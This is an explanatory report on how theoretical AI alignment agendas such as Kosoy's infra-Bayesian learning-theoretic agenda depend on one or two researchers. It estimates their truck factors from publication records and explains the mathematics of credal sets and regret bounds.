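# Alignment research agendas that depend on one or two people: judging and reducing the risk that they end

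## What it means for an agenda to depend on one or two people

AI alignment is research on how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what the people responsible for them intend, including systems that may become far more capable than those people. Many researchers work with existing language models, training them, studying their internals and testing how they behave. A smaller group works on theory, asking what it would mean mathematically for an agent to have goals, to learn safely or to let someone switch it off.

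Some theoretical alignment agendas depend on very few people. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how an agent should learn when none of its hypotheses describes the world completely, comes largely from Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel. John Wentworth leads the work on natural abstractions, which starts from the conjecture that very different minds will tend to form the same high-level concepts. A handful of researchers have written formal accounts of corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for it. Any of these agendas could stop if one or two people moved on. Concentration risk is the risk that an agenda stops, or loses much of its value, because too few people work on it.

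A research agenda is a line of work that spans several papers and is held together by shared aims, methods and usually a few leading people. The boundaries are blurry. The 2025 Shallow Review, a yearly survey of technical AI safety research, sorts the field into about 70 agendas, and its *Methodology* says that methods, aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators" may unite an agenda. At one end it puts the Circuits work at the AI company Anthropic, which is very coherent. At the other is "iterative alignment", the enormous effort to make each generation of models behave a bit better, which has no leader and would not end if any one person resigned.

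The compilers also made their 2025 list less "charisma-based" than the previous year's, grouping work by type of solution instead. That is probably the better way to map the field, but it is less helpful to a funder worried about concentration, because a category that lists twenty people can contain a line of thought that only one of them knows how to extend.

### What a lead does

An agenda's lead is the person who sets its direction and comes up with most of its ideas. Proving theorems and running experiments are the visible parts of the job and the easiest to share with others. The lead also chooses the problems, judges the results, explains the aim to outsiders and raises the money.

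Kosoy's case shows how much of this can fall on one person. Her group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), consists of her and Appel. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* is her undated application for money to hire a third researcher, posted on Manifund, a website where donors pick projects to fund. In it she named three areas of focus. The first is how learning algorithms exploit the way the world's regularities are built from smaller parts. The second is agents that reason about their own reasoning and avoid irreversible mistakes. The third is settings with several agents, where each has to predict others as complicated as itself. Somebody had to pick those areas from a much longer list of possible questions, and researchers rarely publish their reasons for passing over the rest. A successor would most miss such tacit knowledge, which a researcher uses but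 has not written down.

Judging results is hard to delegate. Any competent mathematician can check whether a proof is valid, but a valid theorem can still be useless for alignment. The *Conference Program* of the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory lists a talk by Kosoy, "Ambiguous Online Learning", with no co-author. Acceptance there is good evidence that the paper is sound learning theory and that the agenda was active in mid-2026. But the reviewers had no reason to consider whether the result helps make AI systems safe, and within the agenda that judgment is left mostly to Kosoy.

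Explaining the agenda to newcomers can also fall to the lead. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, which Will Petillo recorded for relative beginners, Kosoy, the agenda's lead, explains what it is for and why alignment needs more theory. Recruits and donors mostly arrive through explanations like this, so if the lead leaves, an agenda can stop attracting both even while a remaining colleague keeps proving results.

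Kosoy reported that the group had spent about $400,000 in the past year, from five sources: the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a donor lottery, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund had made their grants to her personally and not to CORAL, and money of that kind may well leave with the person. The application for a third researcher raised nothing. Only Kosoy could find, train and pay for someone to reduce the dependence on her, and every month she spent doing so would have taken time from the research.

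A third researcher would not necessarily have solved the problem either. An independent contributor is someone who could keep producing new results in the agenda if the lead left. A junior colleague who proves lemmas the lead suggests is useful, but is not yet an independent contributor, though they may become one. Kosoy listed the possibility that a new hire might not be skilled enough as one of the likely causes of failure.

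### Three questions to keep apart

The risk to an agenda that depends on one person involves three separate questions: how likely the lead is to leave, how much of the work would continue without them, and how valuable the lost work would have been. People who worry about an agenda's future often conflate these questions, though the answers can be very different for the same agenda.

The departure rate is the yearly probability that a given researcher stops working on the agenda. Whether the work would continue without that researcher is a separate question, which the truck factor concerns. Software engineers use this term for the smallest number of people who would have to leave (or be hit by a truck) before most of a project had nobody who knew it. It doesn't measure how likely those people are to leave, so an agenda whose lead stays for thirty years can still have a truck factor of one.

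It is useful to separate the chance that a lead leaves, the share of the work that would then stop, and the value of that work, as an invented example shows. Suppose the lead of agenda A has a 5% chance of leaving in a given year, and all the work would stop if that happened. The expected loss is 5% of the value of the agenda's future work. The lead of agenda B has a 30% chance of leaving, but has trained enough independent contributors that four fifths of the work would go on. The expected loss is 30% of one fifth, or 6%, so B stands to lose a slightly larger share of its value than A despite being better staffed. But if A's future work is worth ten times B's, A still deserves most of the funder's attention because of that difference in value, not because of its staffing.

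The answers also depend on one another. If a lead gives up because the central idea has failed, the agenda was worth less than its supporters believed, and the departure is evidence of that in a way that a departure due to illness is not. Losing a lead can therefore mean a large loss or hardly any, and a funder needs to know why the person left before deciding how much to spend on a replacement.

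### How a lead stops

There is no good data on how much notice funders get, so the middle column of this table is a judgement about what is typical.

| What happens | Warning | Who else goes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The lead takes a job at an AI company | Weeks, since offers stay private until late | Usually nobody, sometimes a colleague or two |
| The lead changes their mind about the agenda | Often a year or more, visible in what they write and stop writing | Those who were relying on the lead's judgement |
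| Exhaustion | Months of slowing output, which a lead who needs the next grant has reason to hide | Usually nobody |
| Illness or death | Little or none | Nobody |
| A grant ends | The end date is in the contract, but news of a refusal can come late | Everyone the grant pays |
| The host closes or changes its mission | Months, if the managers are candid | Everyone the host employs |

The host is the organisation that employs the researcher or administers the grant. The last two rows describe common-cause departures, in which several contributors leave at once for the same reason. A second contributor does little to protect an agenda against such departures if both people are on the same grant.

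Organisations that host alignment research sometimes close, stop doing the research or disband the team. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford closed in 2024. MIRI, for years the main home of mathematical alignment research, stayed open but ended its technical work the same year, according to McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which also lists it as an advocacy organisation. At OpenAI, the leaders of the "superalignment" team quit in 2024, and Holmes reported in The Information that the company then moved the team's researchers into its wider research arm. Those researchers kept their jobs but no longer had their leaders or a separate team.

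Researchers can leave a host and continue the same agenda, though. In June 2026, researchers from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, an alignment theory group, set up a new nonprofit called Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). The move may have helped their research if they took their projects with them to a place with more money. A funder who tracks only staff pages would record a loss, because a group of researchers had left their old hosts.

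Outsiders can get even basic facts wrong, such as whether a group still exists. McAleese lists the Alignment Research Group at New York University as closed in 2024, but NYU (2026) announced in July 2026 that Microsoft had given the group $25,000 and chosen it for an alliance of outside safety testers.

### The size of the field

Researchers usually measure the field in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full-time work or the same amount split among several people. McAleese estimated that technical AI safety had about 600 FTEs in September 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. He listed organisations and guessed each one's staff from team pages, LinkedIn and published output. There seems to be no comparable headcount for 2026. Extrapolating from his fitted growth rate of 21% a year gives roughly 730 FTEs by autumn 2026.

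The true number is probably higher. One reader noticed that McAleese's new list had also raised his figures for earlier years, and inferred that the true count might still be 50 to 100% higher than his. McAleese pointed out in reply that part of the increase for earlier years is an artefact, because the new model gives each organisation its present size for every year since its founding. But another reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, against 30 in the list, and the list mostly omits staff who work on safety only part of the time. The evidence allows little more precision than "several hundred, perhaps a thousand or more". Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, arrived at a similar order of magnitude for the AI companies, roughly estimating that their safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight.

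Publications have grown much faster than headcount. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 34 AI safety papers in 2020 at the conferences it covers and 1,282 in 2025, with the sharpest rise between 2023 and 2024. Most of that growth was in studies that use benchmarks or examine the internals of models, and very little was in the agendas this report covers. McAleese's "agent foundations" category, for mathematical work on the nature of agents, has three active entries: CORAL with two people, Dovetail Research with five and Orthogonal with one. Together they have eight people out of 604, fewer than the ten he gives for MIRI's closed technical programme. He has no entry for natural abstractions.

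People disagree about how few researchers work on the hardest version of the alignment problem. In a forum post titled *PSA* (2026), Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett could name only a few groups working directly on how to align AI systems far smarter than humans: the Alignment Research Center, Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals. A commenter replied that "a few hundred people" do direct alignment work, counting those who study and improve present models. The two sides disagree about whether lessons from present models will apply to much stronger ones. By either count, very few people work on the mathematical programmes.

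### Why small mathematical programmes are the most exposed

An agenda's dependence on one or two people is only partly a matter of small size. More than half of the active organisations in McAleese's list have five people or fewer, but many of them could lose their founder without much harm to the field, because they study language models with methods that hundreds of others know. Someone who leaves an interpretability group leaves behind code, data and a job that the next applicant can learn in months. A mathematical programme with its own definitions and notation takes much longer to learn, and few people have both the training and the desire to work on it. Those who are able to take over often want to pursue an agenda of their own.

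Such agendas also get less feedback. An experimental group can show outsiders that its method beats last year's on some test. The reputation of a theory that is years from any application depends on the people who understand it, and if there are only two, a donor is in effect betting on their word. The field's direction makes that bet less popular. Another commenter under *PSA* thought theoretical alignment was in a slump because it is hard to see how it applies to systems built by trial and error. Someone replied that the Alignment Research Center does theory with a clear route to language models. That seems right, and it suggests that a programme loses more support for being far from current systems than for being mathematical.

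Funding in 2026 supports this. At its launch, Resolution, then called Sequent, described its work as a portfolio of theoretical and empirical bets, any of which could fail, with heavy investment in automation. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, then gave it $160 million, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. That is 400 times what CORAL reported spending in a year. An organisation of that size can lose a lead researcher and continue its other research.

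An agenda can still reasonably begin with one person. The projects compared in the discussion under McAleese's count range from the Apollo programme, at about 400,000 FTEs, to the law of universal gravitation, at one. New theories often start with one person, so a funder who insisted on five independent contributors before paying for any would rarely fund a new theory. Paying one or two salaries is also a cheap way to find out whether an idea is any good. But Newton wrote the *Principia*, and other people could work from it. It is harder to judge whether an agenda has reached the point where others should be able to continue it.

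### The funder's task

A funder starts by finding out who besides the lead produces new results, because the staffing estimates in the annual reviews are too rough to show this. The funder then reads the agenda closely enough to see what a successor would have to learn and how much of it is written down. Past departures give some idea of what usually survives. The funder can then roughly estimate the likely loss and compare it with the price of each remedy, including the option of paying for the research and accepting the risk. Finally, the funder plans for the agenda's end while the lead is still there to help, because once the lead has gone, there may be nobody left who can say which unfinished notes are worth keeping.

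## Counting who really carries an agenda

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), by the research consultancy Arb Research, is the easiest place to look up how many people work on an alignment agenda. It gives an FTE estimate and a few names for most of the agendas it lists. These are the most relevant entries, with one large agenda for comparison.

| Entry | Estimated FTEs | People named |
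| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning-theoretic agenda (includes infra-Bayesianism) | 3 | Kosoy, "Diffractor", Szücs |
| Natural abstractions | 1–10 | Wentworth, Colognese, Lorell, Eisenstat, Rosas |
| Behavior alignment theory (includes most formal accounts of corrigibility) | 1–10 | Potham, Cohen, Harms, Wentworth, Lorell, Thornley |
| Brain-like AGI safety (how brains produce social instincts, and whether AI could have something similar) | 1–5 | Byrnes |
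| Capability evaluations (tests of what AI models can do) | over 100 | Several organisations and their staff |

The compilers spent about two hours on each entry, compared with about one hour for *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024). They used only public information and say they don't specialise in most of what they covered. They also don't explain how they arrived at the staffing figures. They thank Kosoy, Wentworth and Steven Byrnes for unspecified help, so those leads had a chance to correct gross errors about their own agendas, though they may never have looked at the numbers.

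The figures for the AI companies' "iterative alignment" work show how rough these estimates are. The compilers estimated more than 1,000 FTEs in 2024 and more than 500 "in some sense" in 2025. They also think the field grows by about 20% a year, so half the staff very probably didn't leave.

A range of 1–10 FTEs doesn't show whether an agenda depends on one person, because it covers both an agenda that one resignation would end and an agenda with ten people. Even an exact figure wouldn't show how many people have ideas of their own, since three FTEs could be three such people or one such person and two assistants. The "less charisma-based" categories make this even harder to tell.

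Arb does not seem to have published a 2026 edition yet. In a reply under the 2025 review, one of the compilers wrote that they were thinking of replacing the annual list with one they would update in real time.

A funder can get a better answer for a single agenda in a few days:

1. List what the agenda produced in the past year.
2. List the authors of each output.
3. Find out who originated the ideas.
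4. Ask who could produce the next result alone.

Arb's entries are a good start for the list of outputs, but somebody should open every link. A commenter from AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, pointed out that all three outputs listed for its agenda had invented titles, although the links led to real work. A critique listed in the same entry did not exist.

### The truck-factor algorithm

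Software engineers have a way to get from a list of authors to a truck factor. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, describe a program that does it from the record of who changed which file. It has five steps:

1. List the source files in the latest version, leaving out documentation and code that comes from other projects.
2. Merge aliases, since one developer may use several names and email addresses.
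3. Trace the history of each file, including changes of file name.
4. Decide who knows each file well enough to maintain it.
5. Remove developers one at a time, starting with whoever knows the most files, until fewer than half the files have anyone left who knows them. The number removed is the truck factor.

To decide who knows a file, the program gives each developer a score:

score = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

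FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, DL is the number of changes the developer made to it, and AC is the number of changes other people made. Creating a file therefore adds about as much to a developer's score as seven later changes, and the score falls slowly as others change the file. A developer counts as one of the file's authors if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file.

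Avelino and colleagues ran the program on 133 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The truck factor was one in 34% of them and two or less in 65%. The Linux operating system had the highest, at 57. According to *Knowledge Islands* (2024), a paper about concentrated knowledge in software teams, the program's algorithm did best when other researchers compared it with two alternatives.

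Avelino and colleagues then asked the developers whether the results were right. For 84% of the projects with a clear answer, the developers agreed at least partly that the algorithm had found their main authors. For only 53% did they agree at least partly that losing those people would put the project in trouble. Most of those who disagreed said that somebody else could take over. That is plausible for a popular project with hundreds of volunteers, so the algorithm probably overstates the risk to large open-source projects. There is less reason to expect a volunteer to take over a small mathematical agenda.

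The result also depends heavily on what one counts. Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs, had a truck factor of 250 when the researchers included the thousands of short installation recipes that volunteers had written, and 2 when they excluded the recipes.

### Applying it to the learning-theoretic agenda

Papers and posts can take the place of files. An output is orphaned when all its authors have gone. The funder removes people one at a time, from the most outputs to the fewest, until more than half of the outputs are orphaned.

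Arb lists four papers and posts from the past year under the learning-theoretic agenda, along with a link to a forum's infra-Bayesianism page:

- Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studies a learner that may give several answers at once, and works out how many mistakes it must make.
- Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove limits on how much reward an agent loses while it learns, when its models only narrow down what the world might do.
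- Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* opens a series of posts that introduces infra-Bayesianism to newcomers.
- Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* repairs a flaw in one branch of the theory.

Aliases can cause the same person to be counted twice, even in a list this short. Arb names "Diffractor" among the agenda's people and "Alexander Appel" among its authors, but the byline of Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* shows that they are the same person.

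Kosoy has the most outputs, with two, and is removed first. The other three people are tied with one each, and the table lists Appel as the next removal, then Gelb.

| Output | Authors | Kosoy leaves | Appel leaves too | Gelb leaves too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Ambiguous Online Learning* | Kosoy | Orphaned | Orphaned | Orphaned |
| *Regret Bounds* | Appel, Kosoy | Covered | Orphaned | Orphaned |
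| *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism* | Gelb | Covered | Covered | Orphaned |
| *Non-Monotonic Physicalism* | Ogren | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Orphaned outputs | | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Two of the four outputs is exactly half, and the rule requires more than half, so it takes a third departure and the truck factor is three. The order of removal doesn't matter here, because no two departures would orphan three outputs.

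With so few outputs, one decision about what to include can change the truck factor. Gelb's post explains existing theory, so a funder counting only new results would leave it out. If Kosoy and Appel left, two of the three remaining outputs would be orphaned, which gives a truck factor of two.

Counting several years of outputs would make the number steadier but also include people who have since moved on. Avelino and colleagues ran into this problem with software projects. Developers of nine projects rejected the program's list of main authors, and six of them said other people had since taken over. For a small agenda, it is probably best to count two or three years and then cross out anyone who has stopped working on it.

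### Who had the ideas

A truck factor of three overstates how safe the learning-theoretic agenda is. The count includes Gelb as able to carry a quarter of the agenda, but her post shows only that she understands the theory well enough to teach it. MIRI commissioned the work, and she continued it at CORAL, Kosoy's group. In her acknowledgements she thanks Kosoy for suggestions "including the mathematical examples". If Kosoy and Appel left, Gelb could still explain what they had already found, which is valuable, but her post doesn't show that she would extend their work.

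The case for counting Ogren is stronger. Infra-Bayesian physicalism describes an agent that doesn't treat itself as separate from the universe and that cares about which computations the universe runs. The original version required the agent's beliefs to obey a "monotonicity principle", which Ogren calls that version's biggest limitation. Ogren wrote new definitions that remove the requirement and proved that they behave as they should. This result is new, though it builds on Kosoy and Appel's framework. Ogren is also Kosoy's spouse, as Kosoy mentions in her list of forum posts, so if one of them left the agenda, the other might well leave too.

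Author lists don't always show where ideas came from. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* begins with a note that a question of Kosoy's inspired the work and that she contributed "several of the core ideas", along with feedback and mentorship. Because she is thanked rather than listed as an author, someone counting only authors would take the post as evidence that the agenda can continue without her. Acknowledgements therefore help show who an agenda depends on, as do its statements of direction. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), which sets out the agenda's key problems and the known ways to attack them, is written by Kosoy alone, in the first person.

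A funder can rerun the algorithm with originators in place of authors, so that an output is orphaned when everyone who supplied its central idea has gone. Suppose Kosoy is credited with *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy and Appel with both the regret bounds and the theory Gelb explains, and Ogren with the new definitions. Kosoy's departure then orphans one output, Appel's orphans two more, and the truck factor is two. A funder who credited Kosoy alone with the ideas behind both Gelb's and Ogren's posts would get one. The same four outputs can therefore give one, two or three, depending on who gets the credit. Two seems the most reasonable answer, but assigning credit takes judgement, and a funder should write down the reasons.

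### Names that mislead

Arb's lists of names can also make an agenda look better staffed than it is. Gergely Szücs is one of the three people it names for the learning-theoretic agenda, but none of the listed outputs is his. He did help organise a recorded lecture course on statistical learning theory for people who want to do such research, which may produce the next contributor. But a funder who read "3 FTEs" next to three names might assume that all three were proving theorems.

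The lists also leave people out. Gelb and Ogren both have outputs in the entry, but Arb names neither of them. Seth Herd has outputs under four agendas but isn't among the named people for any of them. The compilers warn in *Methodology* that omission is not strong evidence that a researcher is irrelevant. Since they used only public information, they would also have missed anyone who contributes mostly through conversation, unpublished notes or checking other people's proofs.

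The largest errors come from categories that are wider than the agenda in question. For brain-like AGI safety, Arb names only Byrnes, but the outputs include work by Herd, by Andreas Stuhlmüller, and by Eli Sennesh and Maxwell Ramstead. A program that counts authors would treat them all as possible replacements for Byrnes, though they may be pursuing related ideas rather than his. The natural abstractions entry is more extreme, because Wentworth's name is on only one of its ten outputs, a paper with David Lorell. If both of them left, nine of the ten would still have an author, and the program would report hardly any damage. But some of those nine, such as the "Platonic representation hypothesis" from machine-learning researchers, come from outside Wentworth's programme, and their presence does not mean that anyone would continue his theory.

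A better count includes only the outputs that use the lead's definitions or try to answer the lead's questions. This shortens the list, usually lowers the truck factor, and limits the count to work that the lead's departure would put at risk.

### When one person appears in several agendas

Wentworth and Lorell appear under both natural abstractions and behavior alignment theory, where Arb lists their proposal for getting an AI system to accept shutdown. A search by name could easily miss the overlap because Arb spells Lorell's surname "Lorrell" in one of the two entries. Abram Demski's work appears under three agendas. He is the only person named under "tiling agents", the study of how an agent could modify itself without losing its goals. He is also named under agent foundations, and he wrote one of the outputs listed under natural abstractions.

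A headcount is too high if it includes the same person in full under more than one agenda. Counting Wentworth and Lorell as a full person each in two agendas, for example, gives four FTEs when there are only two. A funder can prevent this with a table that has a row for each person and a column for each agenda, in which each person's shares of working time add up to no more than one. Only the researchers know these shares, so the funder has to ask them.

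Sharing a lead also links the agendas' risks. Suppose two hypothetical agendas would each stop if its lead left, and any lead has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. If the agendas have different leads who decide independently, the chance of losing both in the same year is 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they share a lead, it is 10%. The expected number of agendas lost is 0.2 a year either way, but a funder who supported both in the hope that one would survive if the other failed has much less protection than it seemed if they share a lead.

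Without Wentworth, natural abstractions would lose its lead researcher, while the corrigibility work would lose one proposal out of several. People such as Elliott Thornley and Max Harms would presumably carry on with their own proposals, but they would not necessarily pick up the one that Wentworth and Lorell had dropped.

### Who could produce the next result alone

Publications cannot fully settle who is an independent contributor. The best public evidence is a new result for which the lead supplied neither the question nor the main idea. First authorship of a paper written with the lead is weaker evidence, and a clear explanation of the lead's work is weaker still.

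Authorship is also becoming a less reliable sign of knowledge as researchers hand more of the writing and proving to AI models. In software engineering, *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) examines how AI-written code affects estimates of who knows each file, and therefore the truck factors based on those estimates. A simple check for a theory paper is to ask an author to explain the hardest proof aloud and say what would fail if one assumption were dropped.

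The rest of the conversation should be about what the person would do without the lead. The funder should ask which problem they would work on next, who thought of it, and which of the lead's conjectures they expect to turn out false. Someone who has only ever worked on assigned problems will probably struggle to answer. The funder should also ask whether the person would want to stay, because someone who could continue the agenda but would prefer to start their own does not reduce its concentration risk. The funder should put the same questions to the lead separately. Leads know their colleagues' abilities best, but they also have grants to win and may describe an assistant as a partner.

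The public record suggests that two people, possibly three, carry the learning-theoretic agenda. Kosoy clearly does. Appel very probably does too, as first author of the regret-bounds paper and co-author of the physicalist framework. Ogren may qualify within physicalism, depending on who suggested the problem and how much Kosoy helped. There is too little evidence to judge Gelb or Szücs. A funder who can talk to only one person should talk to Appel, because without Appel the agenda would depend almost entirely on Kosoy.

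## Infra-Bayesianism and the learning-theoretic agenda

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims to develop a mathematical theory of agents that learn and act. Most of its recent papers are on infra-Bayesianism, which starts from the problem that ordinary Bayesian learning has no guarantee when the true environment lies outside the learner's set of hypotheses.

### When every hypothesis is wrong

A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses about its environment and a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability. It then raises the probability of hypotheses that predict its observations well and lowers the rest. Learning theorists call the setting realizable if the prior gives the true environment any positive probability. In that case, they can prove that the learner's predictions end up close to the truth. Those proofs don't apply if the true environment isn't among the hypotheses.

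Gelb's introduction, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives an example of what can go wrong. A learner watches a series of coin flips and assumes the coin has a fixed but unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Its probability that the next flip will be heads is then (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2). Suppose the flips come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, sixteen heads. After those 31 flips the learner has seen 21 heads, so it gives heads a probability of 22/33, or two thirds, just before 32 tails in a row. It takes eleven tails to bring the estimate down to one half. The same error follows every later run of heads and lasts longer each time.

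Gelb argues that giving the learner more hypotheses wouldn't solve this problem, because an agent can't hold a hypothesis that takes more computing power than it has, and the real world contains the agent itself and often other agents at least as complicated.

A commenter objected that a learner doesn't always need to simulate a process to identify it. Suppose a machine takes in networks of points and lines and always returns either the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to each other or the size of the largest group with no lines between them. Both numbers are very hard to compute for big networks. But a learner can find out which one the machine returns by giving it a network with a line between every pair of points, because the first number is then the number of points and the second is 1. The reply was that this is true but such cases are contrived, and that no set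 of hypotheses that people could write down and a machine could learn would include an exact description of the universe. That seems right for an agent acting in the real world, but it leaves open how often a wrong but close hypothesis is good enough.

### Credal sets and the best worst case

Infra-Bayesian hypotheses can be incomplete. An agent may believe that a coin's chance of heads is somewhere between 40% and 70% and have no view about where in that range it lies, or whether it stays the same from one flip to the next. A credal set represents this kind of belief. It is a nonempty set of probability distributions that is closed, so that it includes its own boundary, and convex, so that any mixture of two members is also a member. Appel and Kosoy define the expected value of a quantity f under a credal set Ψ as the lowest expected value that any distribution μ in the set gives it:

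E_Ψ[f] = min over μ in Ψ of E_μ[f]

The agent then picks the action with the highest worst-case value. If the set has only one member, this rule is ordinary expected-value maximisation.

Suppose the agent can bet on the coin, winning $10 on heads and nothing on tails, or decline and receive $4.50.

| Action | Expected value if heads is 40% likely | Expected value if heads is 70% likely | Worst case |
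| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bet | $4.00 | $7.00 | $4.00 |
| Decline | $4.50 | $4.50 | $4.50 |

The infra-Bayesian agent declines. A Bayesian who thinks every chance between 40% and 70% is equally likely expects $5.50 from the bet and takes it. If the infra-Bayesian agent learned that the chance was at least 50%, the least it could expect from the bet would rise to $5, and it would bet too.

Regret is how far an agent's expected reward falls short of a benchmark. Here the benchmark is the best worst-case value, $4.50 a round, or $450 over 100 rounds. An agent that bets every time on a coin with a 40% chance of heads expects $400, so its regret is $50. An agent that always declines has no regret, even if the chance of heads was 70% and betting would have brought in $700. Appel and Kosoy chose this lenient standard because the usual one, a comparison with the best action in hindsight, is sometimes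 impossible to meet. In some settings, the unavoidable regret under that standard grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

The standard becomes more demanding when the agent has several hypotheses and must learn which of them hold. Suppose it considers both "40% to 70%" and "50% to 70%", and the real chance is always 60%. Both intervals are true of this coin, and the narrower one guarantees an average of at least $5 a round from betting. An agent with low regret against both hypotheses must then average about $5 or more. Since betting on this coin brings in $6 on average and declining brings in $4.50, the agent has to bet in at least about a third of the rounds. So an infra-Bayesian agent doesn't have to act on its most pessimistic hypothesis if it also has a more favourable one that is true.

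### What infradistributions add

Credal sets cause problems when the agent has to update its beliefs partway through a plan. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, one of the 2020 posts that launched the theory, Diffractor and Vanessa explain why with the example of an agent that sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent doesn't know which of two environments it is in and has no probabilities for them. In Copy, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In Reverse Heads, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says, but if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

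Saying "tails" after tails is best, since it helps in Copy and doesn't lower the reward in Reverse Heads. The only remaining choice is what to say after heads. The table gives each plan's expected reward, as calculated before the flip, for an agent that doesn't randomise.

| Plan if the coin lands heads | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Say "heads" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
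| Say "tails" | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The agent should plan to say "tails". But if the coin lands heads and the agent then looks only at what it can still earn, either answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to keep to its plan.

The remedy is for the agent to remember what it would have earned on the branch that didn't happen, which is 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. If it adds those amounts back in, it ranks the two answers as it did before the flip. An infradistribution is, roughly, a set of probability distributions, each with two extra numbers, a scale λ and an offset b. The value of f under each distribution μ is λE_μ[f] + b, and the agent again takes the lowest value in the set. When the agent observes something, it restricts each distribution to the branch that happened and adds the expected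 reward from the other branches to the offset. With a single distribution, this is equivalent to Bayes' rule.

The 2020 posts also deal with environments that respond to the agent's whole policy, such as Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box and leave a smaller sum on the table. The posts handle such cases with the "Nirvana trick". It replaces the predictor with a set of environments, one for each policy the predictor might have foreseen, and gives the agent an enormous reward if it departs from the foreseen policy. Because the agent plans for the worst, it can ignore the environments in which the prediction turns out wrong.

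### What the theory is supposed to do for alignment

In the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy says the aim is to analyse learning algorithms when nobody can assume that the environment is among the hypotheses. An AI system that serves people is in this situation because it has to learn about its users and other AI systems, some of them as complex as itself.

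*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some set. A strategy that does well against everything in the set may not itself belong to it. If Bob uses such a strategy, Alice's assumption about him is false and her guarantees no longer hold.

In the application for a third researcher, Kosoy described the intended end product as formal proofs that an alignment method works under clearly stated assumptions, and named "Physicalist Superimitation" as one candidate method. The published results are far from such a proof. They concern abstract learners in simple settings, and Kosoy and Pathak call their paper a small step.

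### What the group has proved since 2025

In their 2025 paper on regret bounds, published at the Conference on Learning Theory, Appel and Kosoy ask when an agent with incomplete hypotheses can learn. They call a problem learnable if some algorithm's regret grows no faster than T^p, where T is the number of rounds and p is less than 1. The average regret per round then shrinks towards zero.

Their answer depends on the decision-estimation coefficient, which other theorists had introduced for ordinary hypotheses. Roughly, it measures how much regret an agent risks from hypotheses that differ from its current beliefs by at most a small amount ε. The problem is learnable if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and the agent can make good enough estimates. No algorithm can learn the problem if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε. The bounds on regret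 aren't tight. When the coefficient shrinks like the square root of ε, for example, the upper bound grows like T^(3/4) and the lower bound like T^(1/2).

To get good estimates, Appel and Kosoy built an algorithm that works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis is a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts contradict it, and one extra bettor profits if the forecasts are too optimistic. The bettors' total wealth never changes, so none of them can keep winning, which limits how wrong the forecasts can be in the long run.

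The paper improves on earlier results in two special cases. In one, an agent learns over many episodes to act in a world with finitely many states, where an adversary partly controls what happens next. The best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3), where T is the number of episodes, and the new one grows like T^(1/2). For a million episodes, ignoring other factors, this lowers the bound from 10,000 to 1,000. Appel and Kosoy didn't provide an algorithm that runs fast enough to use.

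In "Ambiguous Online Learning", Kosoy leaves out probabilities and lets each hypothesis give a set of allowed answers. One of her examples is a program that compresses computer code and has to learn the language's rules as it goes. In Python, a file that begins "2=" must continue with another "=", but many symbols may follow "2==". The learner predicts a set of symbols and succeeds if the set includes the symbol that comes next and none that the true rules forbid.

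Kosoy proved that, for every set of hypotheses, the number of mistakes the best learner must make in N rounds either stays below a fixed limit, grows like the square root of N, or grows in proportion to N, apart from logarithmic factors. The square-root case does not occur in ordinary online learning. The theorem assumes that one of the hypotheses is true, but a hypothesis that allows several answers can be true without being a complete description.

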